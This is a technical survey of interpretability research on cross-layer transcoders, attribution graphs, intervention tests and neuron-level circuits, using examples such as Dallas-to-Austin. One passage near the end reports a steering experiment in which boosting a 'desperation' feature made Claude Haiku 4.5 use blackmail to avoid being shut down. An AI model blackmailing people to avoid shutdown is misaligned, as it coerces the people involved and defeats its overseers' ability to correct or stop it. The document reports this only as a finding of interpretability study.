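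The tanh function in the penalty further reduces the amount added by the extra decoder. Suppose a feature's activation, multiplied by the constant inside the tanh, is 1. With one decoder vector of length 1, the feature's penalty is tanh(1) ≈ 0.76 times $\lambda$. A second decoder vector of the same length raises the penalty to tanh(1.41) ≈ 0.89 times $\lambda$, an increase of 0.13$\lambda$. A separate feature at the later layer would add 0.76$\lambda$. For a strongly active feature, the tanh is already close to 1, so the second decoder adds almost nothing.

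A shortcut that uses a shallow lookup table also usually needs many more entries than a computation in stages has parts. With only 16 possible inputs, eight features were enough. The researchers acknowledge that a language model may have too many cases for some lookup tables to be feasible, which would force the CLT to keep the intermediate steps.

### Signs of shortcuts in language models

If CLTs take shortcuts in real models, their features should be concentrated in the early layers. The researchers trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2, with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in layer 0 as in later layers. The per-layer transcoders, which they trained jointly in the same way, had a similar number in every layer.

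A related pattern appeared in public dictionaries for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Across several dozen prompts, nearly all the positive contribution to the cross-layer transcoder's top output came from features in layers 0 and 1. With per-layer transcoders, it accumulated roughly evenly across the layers. The two sets of dictionaries came from different developers, so some of the difference may reflect how they were trained.

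Concentration in early layers doesn't prove that the CLT has skipped a step. A model may compute a feature once and then amplify it in the same direction over many layers. A CLT is meant to represent this as a single feature at the first of those layers that writes to the rest. The researchers suggest checking whether the intermediate result lies in a different direction from the final one. In the Boolean network it does, so the second layer transforms the result rather than just amplifying it.

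The analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" shows both patterns. The chain of Copenhagen features that per-layer transcoders find looks like amplification. But these features also activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. Ameisen and colleagues report that the CLT's graph does not show this exchange. They consider this omission unfaithful to the extent that the exchange also occurs in the original model.

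The two kinds of dictionary can also support different conclusions about what a model has learned. The MIT licence, a short text attached to much open-source software, contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 predicts "sell" with near certainty. The researchers used per-layer transcoders and found two groups of late-layer features behind the prediction. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. They concluded that ordinary grammar accounts for much of the prediction and that memorization adds a correction.

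In the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph, the important features connect mainly to layers 0 and 1, which suggests that the model has simply memorized the text. The researchers found no counterpart in this graph to the verb-list features. Yet the verb-list features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

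This is good evidence that the verb-list features correspond to something Gemma uses, but it doesn't show how much of the prediction depends on memory. Nobody knows the true circuit, and the researchers accept that the model may use a shallow lookup and that the intermediate structure may be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. The case could also result from a gap in one particular CLT, which had too few features to include the verb lists.

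A task with a partly known mechanism gives a better comparison. Earlier research had found neurons in GPT-2 that complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" by promoting years later than the starting year. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied a CLT to this sentence and found relevant features, but some were much narrower than the known neurons. One affected the answer only for starting years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11. These look more like entries in a table than a general comparison of numbers. However, Goodfire selected the features using a single sentence about 1711, which would tend to favor features specific to years near 11.

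Because a CLT is biased toward skipping steps, the Dallas graph might show direct connections from Dallas to Austin even if the model always went through Texas. Those connections are therefore weak evidence that the model itself takes a shortcut. The Texas step is harder to dismiss as an artifact, because it appears in the graph despite that bias.

### Jacobians of real transcoders

Researchers can compare Jacobians without knowing the true circuit. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for one layer of Gemma 3 4B and found a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely copy a single neuron. The remaining features reached only about 0.05 by themselves, and other layers gave similar results.

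These figures are low, but the target isn't 1 if Olah is right about the blur from superposition. A transcoder's structure also limits the match, because its Jacobian can have at most one independent direction per active feature, perhaps a few dozen in total, while an MLP layer's Jacobian can have thousands.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined two open CLTs. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the layer it read from, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But the same pattern could also appear in a CLT that works as intended, because no single neuron should closely match a feature that several layers compute together.

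### Shorter paths, and whether the difference matters

Anthropic knew CLTs carried this risk but chose them because they shorten the paths an analyst has to interpret, from an average of 3.7 steps to 2.3 on the Copenhagen prompt.

Shorter paths also reduce what Ameisen and colleagues call chain-breaking. If a dictionary lacks one feature in a long chain, the analyst can't trace the path further back. If each link has a 90% chance of being present, a chain of seven links is complete only 48% of the time. Per-layer transcoders may therefore fail to show where an answer came from, even if they follow the model's layers more closely.

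Some researchers would go further and ask whether unfaithfulness matters at all when the replacement predicts the model's behaviour on new inputs. A simplified one-step version of the Boolean network helps to test this view:

$$\begin{aligned} i' ={}& \text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3) + \text{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3) \\ &+ \text{ReLU}(-a+b+c-d-3) + \text{ReLU}(-a+b-c+d-3) \end{aligned}$$

Each term matches one of the four combinations that make the expression true. The result equals $i$ on all 16 training inputs, and also for any inputs between −1 and 1. Someone who only needed the output for inputs in that range could use either formula.

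The formulas disagree outside it. With a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the original network gives e = 2 and so i = 1, while the one-step formula gives 0. They also disagree when someone changes an intermediate value. On the inputs 1, −1, 1, −1, setting e to zero in the original network changes the answer from 1 to 0. The one-step formula doesn't use e, so its answer stays at 1.

Agreement on outputs is therefore enough for some purposes, but only over the range that someone has checked. It isn't enough to tell whether a model worked through a problem or recalled the answer, or to predict what an edit to the model will do. The paper with the Boolean example also treats faithfulness as the stricter requirement, because two methods of multiplication can agree on every pair of numbers and still take different steps.

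### Training for faithfulness

The simplest proposals change the CLT's loss or limit how many layers each feature can write to. Penalizing the sum of the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors would make the penalty for writing to N layers grow as about N instead of √N. In an informal trial on Qwen 3, this made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers. Limiting each feature to the next five layers, for example, would rule out the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training, but a feature could still skip steps within those five layers.

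Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, change the units. Each unit in their method, called MOLT, applies a small matrix to the layer's input when a condition holds:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x - b_t)\; U_tV_t\,x$$

Here $\phi$ switches transform $t$ on or off, and $U_tV_t$ is its matrix. Unlike a transcoder feature, which always writes in one direction, a transform can write in many directions, depending on the input. One transform could in principle apply the same rule to many numbers, while a transcoder would need a feature for each case.

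On Anthropic's 18-layer research model, MOLTs matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders with the same number of active units. The transcoders' match also seemed to get worse as they grew, so increasing size alone may not help. But the transforms in a MOLT have no fixed output for an analyst to label, so MOLTs need a separate set of features to describe the transforms' inputs and outputs. Some transforms had no clear role in the resulting graphs.

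Other methods test intermediate states during training. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses a "bridging loss", which takes the activations of one model partway through, runs them through the remaining layers of the other, and penalises any change in the final prediction. This requires the two models' intermediate states to be interchangeable. Whether the test detects a shortcut can depend on the direction of the swap. In the Boolean example, the CLT's state after the first layer is exactly right, so the original second layer would turn it into the right answer and the swap would reveal no problem. The reverse swap would expose the shortcut, because the CLT's second layer has no active features to process the original's state.

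Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, abandon the imitation layer altogether. Their method, VPD, splits each of the model's own weight matrices into simple parts:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each $U_cV_c^\top$ is a matrix that reads from one direction and writes to one direction, and $\Delta$ is the remainder. A second network estimates how necessary each part is at every token. Training then weakens or removes the unnecessary parts in different combinations and penalises any change in the output. Some combinations are random, and others come from a search for those that change the output most.

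Testing many combinations is stricter than removing all the unnecessary parts at once. Suppose one part raises an output by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would look unnecessary in a single test. Removing either one alone changes the output by 5, so VPD has to count both as necessary. In the Boolean network, VPD would also have to keep the second layer's weights, because the parts must add up to the original weights and the network gets the answer wrong without that layer's weights.

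Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition had about 10,000 parts, of which an average of 205 were necessary at each token. With the same number of active parts, it damaged the model's predictions less than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders did. That advantage disappeared when the researchers trained and tested all the methods on the same objectives, although VPD depended less on the choice of objective.

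The decomposition is still far from exact. When the model ran on only the parts judged necessary, it predicted about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training. The decomposition also had limited resistance to the damaging combinations. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst combination, but 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete resistance would be desirable, and how much a faithful decomposition should have is an open question.

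## What intervention experiments can confirm

To check an attribution graph, researchers change features in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph's predictions. In the Dallas graph, the Dallas features feed the Texas features but not the "say a capital" features. Suppressing the Dallas features should therefore weaken the Texas and "say Austin" features but not change "say a capital". Lindsey and colleagues found this pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the model named other state capitals instead of Austin. When they suppressed the features for the word "capital" instead, "say a capital" and "say Austin" weakened while Texas barely changed.

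### Effects that the method guarantees

A cross-layer feature is hard to suppress cleanly because it writes to many layers. If researchers changed its contribution at every layer as the model ran, they could count its effect twice, because a change at layer 2 may already alter layer 3's output. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use constrained patching. They choose an intervention layer, compute the changed MLP outputs up to that layer in advance, and hold them at those values. Later layers respond to the change, but the attention patterns stay as they were in the unmodified run.

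This procedure makes some confirmations automatic. Suppose a graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C raising the score of a word. Suppressing A will almost automatically lower B, because with attention frozen the experiment measures the same fixed weights that produced the edge from A to B. Only the effects on C and on the word can contradict the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as their most important evidence. In the Dallas experiment, the switch to another capital is stronger evidence than the drop in the Texas features.

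### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A circuit is a set of components and connections thought to produce some behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls a circuit necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when the activations everywhere else are replaced with those from a corrupted version of the prompt.

Specificity means that these particular components matter, not just their number. *MechRL* (2026), which trains AI agents to find circuits, checks this by substituting a random circuit of the same size. For an intervention, specificity also means leaving other behaviour intact. In Anthropic's study of 129 multiple-choice questions, suppressing one refusal feature restored most of the right answers. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the study reports no broad test of side effects.

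A real cause can fail the test of necessity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the route through Texas adds 6 to the score of "Austin", a direct route from Dallas adds 4, and the next-best word scores 3:

| Routes left intact | Score of "Austin" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | Austin |
| Texas only | 6 | Austin |
| Direct only | 4 | Austin |
| Neither | 0 | Another word |

Removing either route leaves the answer unchanged, so an analyst who looked only at the answer would conclude that neither route matters. Here the score still drops, because the two routes' signals are added together. If a later component used the larger signal instead of the sum, two signals of 5 would give 5, and so would either one alone. The analyst would then have to remove both routes, or test each by itself, to find them.

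*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) distinguishes overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough to produce an effect, from preemption, in which an active cause keeps a backup from acting. Removing the active cause brings in the backup. For example, some attention heads take over when researchers disable others. Ameisen and colleagues consider it too restrictive to require that a mechanism be strictly necessary for an answer, since they often saw several mechanisms contribute in parallel.

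Redundancy also makes it easier to find explanations that pass intervention tests. If several routes are each enough to produce a behaviour, an analyst can isolate any one of them, show that it is sufficient, and present it as the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* regards this as a deeper problem for causal methods than chance findings, because more data doesn't remove it, although more targeted interventions can.

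### How well the graphs predicted effects

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs more systematically than the case studies do. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph in turn and recorded how much each later feature changed. They then compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match exactly, was 0.72.

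The graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which features affect which others most. But the comparison used absolute values, so it did not test whether the graph had the sign right, and a ranking does not measure the size of an effect. Some of the agreement may also be automatic, because each intervention covered the feature's own layer and the next two, and direct effects within that range can differ little from what the graph predicts.

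In another test, on 18L, they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original and compared the results. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. These figures fit together. If $u$ is the original's response and $v$ is the replacement's, and both have the same length, then

$$\frac{\lVert u-v\rVert^2}{\lVert u\rVert^2} = 2(1-\cos\theta) = 2(1-0.8) = 0.4$$

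The error at this point is about as large as the difference in direction alone would produce. Over further layers, the direction gradually became less accurate, and the size of the response became badly wrong. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalization is the cause. When a vector grows, the original model rescales it, but the local replacement model keeps dividing by the old number.

Larger dictionaries did not help. With the largest ones, the direction was slightly less accurate and the errors in size were worse. One layer after the change, per-layer transcoders had a smaller error than the cross-layer transcoder, but in the largest versions their errors then built up slightly faster. Attention was also frozen in both models, so the test leaves out any difference caused by changes in attention.

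The graphs are therefore most reliable for effects a few layers away, but many published claims concern longer chains, such as the one from a word in the prompt to the answer.

### Why the case studies are weaker evidence than they look

Almost all the interventions in the case studies had the expected effects despite these errors. This is partly because the tests were easy to pass, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge.

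The intervention experiments usually changed a whole supernode (a group of features) at once. If five features in a group each raise a word's score by 1 and a sixth lowers it by 2, suppressing the group lowers the score by 3. The test succeeds even if the graph is wrong about the sixth feature.

The experiments also tested mainly the direction of each effect. When Haiku calculated 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 or a final 9 changed the last digit of the answer, which supports the claim that these features affect it. Only one of the two results fits the more exact account that Haiku adds the remaining digit to itself. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as that account predicts, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. Suppressing the features for a final 9 should then have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91.

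The researchers also typically tried several intervention layers and used the one with the largest effect. Suppose an irrelevant group had a 5% chance of passing at any one layer. Over ten independent attempts, its chance of passing at least once would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real chance is probably lower. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) raises the same concern about searches through many candidate circuits and proposes error bounds that stay valid however long the search continues.

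The changes were often stronger than any that occur in normal use. A feature's activation can't fall below zero, but the researchers routinely set it to a negative multiple of its original value. In the acronym example, suppressing the feature that promotes an A had only a minor effect at −1 times its original activation and a clear effect at −5 times. They argue they have to overcompensate because their features capture only part of each mechanism. This is plausible, but a strong change can also disrupt something unrelated. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes work by Cassano and colleagues (2026) on erasing concepts from image generators. At typical strengths, between 45% and 100% of the altered activations were outside the normal range of sizes, and about half the images had visible defects.

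The choice of examples matters too. Lindsey and colleagues tried to run their tests only after choosing a case, which limits how far they could select cases because the tests succeeded. *DifFRACT* gives an explicit selection rule. The researchers built about 150 graphs and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later worked.

### Steering a model by a route it does not use

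Even a large, repeatable effect on the output doesn't prove that the model uses the feature in question. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* cites work by Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which an intervention seemed to confirm a mechanism but worked through a normally dormant pathway.

For example, suppose a layer has two numbers. The first is 1 on prompts about Texas and −1 on prompts about California, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second, which is always 0 on ordinary prompts. The direction (1, 1) separates the two states perfectly, so it looks like a state feature. To give a California prompt the Texas value along this direction, a researcher has to add (1, 1), which turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The second number is now 1, so the output may change, even though neither number influenced the answer before.

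A feature can be active and have a suitable label without affecting the model's answer. In preliminary experiments that Anthropic reported in May 2026, a Claude model asked for the colour of grass activated two features that looked nearly identical. Both respond to the colour green in code and promote words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

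The features each one connects to explain the difference. The effective feature leads to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The ineffective one leads mostly to features for hexadecimal colour codes. If this reading is right, suppressing the second feature should affect the model's answer when the question is about such a code. When it was suppressed, the model gave the hex value of green as 0000FF, which is blue, instead of 00FF00.

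The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random ordering would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
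|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Texts and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing, and downstream connections helped only modestly. With four candidates, adding these connections to the texts and promoted words would improve the right feature's average position from about 2.3 to 2.1. These figures are imprecise because there were only ten groups, and the groups were deliberately hard, since every candidate looked plausible.

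The same report describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The model normally refuses. Strengthening one of several "desperation" features made it blackmail, while strengthening the others did not. This shows that strengthening the feature can cause blackmail, but not that the model relies on that feature when nobody intervenes.

### How published circuits have fared

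The clearest count of circuits that pass formal tests is from Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They examined six published circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers. Two came from small models whose mechanism a programmer had written into the weights, and four from ordinary trained models. Each circuit faced three strict tests:

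- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to do better than the other.
- **Independence:** with the circuit removed, the rest of the model's performance should no longer vary with the full model's.
- **Minimality:** every connection in the circuit should matter more than a connection added at random.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
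|---|---|---|---|
| Both hard-coded circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeating an earlier sequence (induction) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing which of two people receives something | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing a date with a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

None of the four discovered circuits matched its model, though Shi and colleagues stress that the circuits were far from random selections of components. A circuit can fail tests this strict even if it captures much of a mechanism.

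Work from 2026 has mostly examined the tests themselves. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the common faithfulness score, which measures how well a circuit preserves the model's output when all activations outside it are replaced with others. They compared pairs of equally large circuits that automatic methods had found for four tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts.

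The score's reliability also depended on the replacement activations. In a separate comparison using edited versions of the published circuit for later years, the worse circuit scored higher in 4.4% of pairs when the replacements came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. A circuit may score well because it handles unnatural inputs well. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals, they corrected 96 of 100 selected errors.

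In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models. Circuits found with common words had different connections from those found with rare words, but both kinds worked about equally well on common and rare words. A core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the performance in all but the smallest model. A difference in connections is therefore weak evidence that two circuits use different mechanisms.

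They also found that a coarse test can hide a circuit's failures. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections the circuit leaves out. Doing so raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Suppressing a supernode in an attribution graph has a similar weakness, because it tests the group's total effect, not the individual arrows drawn from it.

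Whether two models appear to share a circuit can depend on how they are compared. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) found high overlap between the attention heads selected in two versions of a small model, but the overlap fell sharply when they broke ties between equally scored heads at random.

These studies concern circuits made of whole components, so their pass rates don't apply to features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* found no standalone audit of the faithfulness of cross-layer transcoders or attribution graphs.

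### A strong test, applied to Dallas

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a checklist for circuit claims that includes necessity, sufficiency, new data, random baselines and stability across training seeds. Its example, a toy circuit, met most of the criteria but had no evidence of stability. For a mechanism in an attribution graph, a strong test needs five things:

1. **A prediction fixed in advance.** It should name the features, the layer, the strength of the change and roughly how large the effect will be.
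2. **Matched random controls.** These should change the same number of features at the same layers and strengths, with the same freedom to search for a good setting.
3. **New prompts.** The analyst should not have used them to label or group the features.
4. **A second dictionary or training seed.** Otherwise the mechanism may reflect how one dictionary happened to divide up the model's activity.
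5. **A rival hypothesis that predicts something else.** An effect that both hypotheses predict can't decide between them.

The Texas step meets some of these conditions. Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels beforehand but did not predict the size of the effects. Other groups found the same step in Gemma 2 on many new prompts, but that does not replace checking Haiku with a second dictionary.

When Birardi and Paulo swapped features in Gemma, the labelled groups redirected the answer to Austin for 40 of the 49 other states. Features chosen by their influence in the graph did so for only 6, and matched random features never did. Attention was free to change in these experiments, so they avoid some of the guaranteed effects. But the default setting amplified the target features to 20 times their original activation, so it is unclear whether the model uses them the same way at normal strength.

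The main rival is that the model goes straight from Dallas to Austin and the Texas features are a by-product. Another possibility is that these features have the wrong label and carry the name of the capital, not the identity of the state. Three experiments would help to separate the hypotheses:

| Experiment | If Texas is a step on the way | If a rival is right |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features but hold the Texas features at their normal level | The score of "Austin" partly recovers | By-product: it does not recover |
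| Ask for the state's largest city and swap Texas for California | "Los Angeles" | Wrong label: the swap favours "Sacramento" |
| Give the Texas features the values they have on a prompt about Houston | "Austin" remains the answer | Features specific to Dallas: "Austin" weakens |

The Houston experiment follows the logic of causal scrubbing, a method that *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes. Causal scrubbing replaces activations with those from another input that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is true. Because the values come from a real prompt, the test avoids extreme activations.

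If the model still answered "Austin" with the Texas features suppressed, that would not refute the mechanism, since the direct route might be enough. The strongest evidence against it would be if "Austin" did not recover in the first experiment even with the Texas features at their normal level and the rest of the route intact, and if this held across many cities and with a second dictionary. The Texas features would then be active on the prompt and able to steer the answer, but the model would not be using them to get from Dallas to Austin.

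## Whether the model's own neurons can replace the dictionary

The Texas step in the Dallas example would be more convincing if researchers could find it without a feature dictionary. In principle they can, because an MLP layer's output is already an exact sum of what its neurons write:

$$y = \sum_i a_i\,w_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $w_i$ is the fixed vector it writes to the residual stream. A graph with neurons as its nodes has no reconstruction error and uses no trained substitute that could add its own features or shortcuts. But it is useful only if a person can interpret the neurons and an answer depends on few enough of them to follow.

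Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons seemed hard to interpret. Anthropic's 2023 *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. A human rater who didn't know which were which found the features far more interpretable than the neurons.

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues again found dictionary features clearly more interpretable than neurons, but they included only neurons whose activation passed a threshold. A strongly active neuron may have less effect on the next word than a weakly active one. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that Ameisen and colleagues did not make the most direct comparison, which is to run the same kind of attribution on the neurons.

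### Choosing neurons by their effect

Arora and colleagues ran attribution on the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences that test subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". If $m$ is the logit of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, each neuron $v$ gets the score

$$\text{attribution}(v) = \Delta v\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

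where $\Delta v$ is the difference in the neuron's activation between the two sentences. Suppose a neuron has activation 3 after "parents" and 1 after "parent", and each unit of activation raises $m$ by 0.2. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4.

The derivative comes from a method called RelP, which freezes everything that a local replacement model freezes, and also part of each neuron's nonlinearity. The usual alternative, integrated gradients, averages the derivative over several points between the two activations. In this experiment, integrated gradients took ten backward passes through the model, compared with one for RelP, and found less accurate circuits in almost all settings.

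Neurons in recent models need a further correction because each one multiplies two numbers that both depend on the layer's input. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the activation is 6, but an ordinary gradient calculation assigns 6 to each, or 12 in total. RelP halves both contributions so they add up to the activation.

The researchers also got circuits about a hundred times smaller by measuring the neurons themselves, just after the nonlinearity. Earlier comparisons had instead used the coordinates of the MLP's output vector, each of which mixes contributions from all the neurons.

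To test a circuit, the researchers replaced all activations outside it with their averages and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. They then averaged the activations inside the circuit instead, which should make the preference disappear. Roughly 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave near-perfect results on both tests. SAE circuits needed about as many units.

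This comparison measures how many units it takes to reproduce a behaviour, so a neuron that nobody can interpret counts the same as a readable feature. It favoured the SAEs by allowing their error terms to be nodes in a circuit. The main experiment used four simple sentence patterns and did not include transcoders, the type of dictionary used in most attribution graphs. It shows that neurons can reproduce a behaviour with as few units as SAE features, but not that they are as easy to understand.

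### Dallas without a dictionary

The same team also traced 50 questions about state capitals in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. For the Dallas question, they kept each neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the top five next tokens, which left 257. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

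Changing the activity of any group except the "state" group altered the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of the questions.

Finding a Texas step in the model's own neurons is good evidence that the step is not an artifact of the dictionaries. The match between all six groups is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and already knew what Lindsey and colleagues had found. They also chose a strength for each group from a range of −4 to 4 times its normal activity.

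Neuron labels can be as imprecise as feature labels. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un".

### The classic mixed neurons reconsidered

In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a broader case for neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He calls the essay a "working hypothesis" and argues in it that researchers misread the standard evidence for superposition, including evidence he helped publish.

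The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, Cammarata now finds that the neuron detects a pointed V shape. Fox faces, some flames and some jets of water also activate it, and rounded shapes suppress it.

In another example, a 2020 paper by Cammarata, Olah and others described a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car in a combination of those neurons for later layers to use. Cammarata now writes that nothing uses the combination. 高 (2026) explains in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that, under the new interpretation, the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, which can include both cars and dogs.

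Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata blames weak visualization tools and an architecture that made the later layers overflow. With a more modern architecture but the same model size and training data, he finds that 99–100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret.

He also tested what a network does when it has too few neurons. Superposition predicts that individual neurons will respond to unrelated things. According to 高, he cut one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. The ten neurons responded to broader sets of things, but the things in each set were still related. For example, one neuron responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

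This is evidence against superposition in that layer. But curves at different angles are similar, so a neuron that responds to several of them still makes sense. It's less clear how a language model would represent thousands of facts that have little in common.

*Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* summarises an earlier experiment in which a change to the MLP layers raised the share of neurons with a clear interpretation from 35% to 60%. The change may also have hidden other features and made them harder to interpret.

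### Neurons in language models

Each neuron has two "poles", its positive and its negative activations. Cammarata's preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B is that about 90% of these poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He does not yet understand 2–4%. In the automated study he started at OpenAI in 2023, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. DeepTech深科技 cautions against comparing that figure with the Qwen3-32B estimate, because the models, tools and criteria were all different.

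The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting weak activations would give the neuron more jobs. He describes many mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends its role step by step. One neuron started by detecting the string "iy", then detected "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original string.

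The history of that neuron makes sense, but a chain of associations can link almost any two things. A researcher who accepts every plausible chain would classify very few neurons as arbitrary mixtures. A fair test would have to check whether real neurons fit such chains better than random combinations of neurons do.

Goodfire followed the essay in November with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides the neurons in each MLP layer into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%.

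For example, a loss of 2 nats per token would have risen to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct next token would have fallen by about 6%. This average effect is small, but the effect on particular tasks could be larger.

Tigges and colleagues also traced what drives each neuron and which later neurons use its output. They grouped these connections into modes, each representing a distinct role. Most neurons had only one mode, or one whose effects far outweighed the others. But the researchers say some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

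*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what a neuron writes as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron wrote two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

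A model could have clean neurons and still use superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, an analyst might understand each neuron but still find weak, meaningless connections between neurons that share the residual stream.

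### How many neurons a model needs

Goodfire's pruning result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model needed per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
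| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The share of neurons needed fell as the models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. The larger Gemma model has 36 times as many neurons, though, so the number needed rose about twentyfold. The falling share suggests that each neuron is becoming more selective, but an analyst has more neurons to read.

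Goodfire's own figure of 7.8% also leaves out the shared expert in each layer, which is always on, unlike the experts that the router chooses. The pruning did not touch the shared expert. With it included, the pruned model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%.

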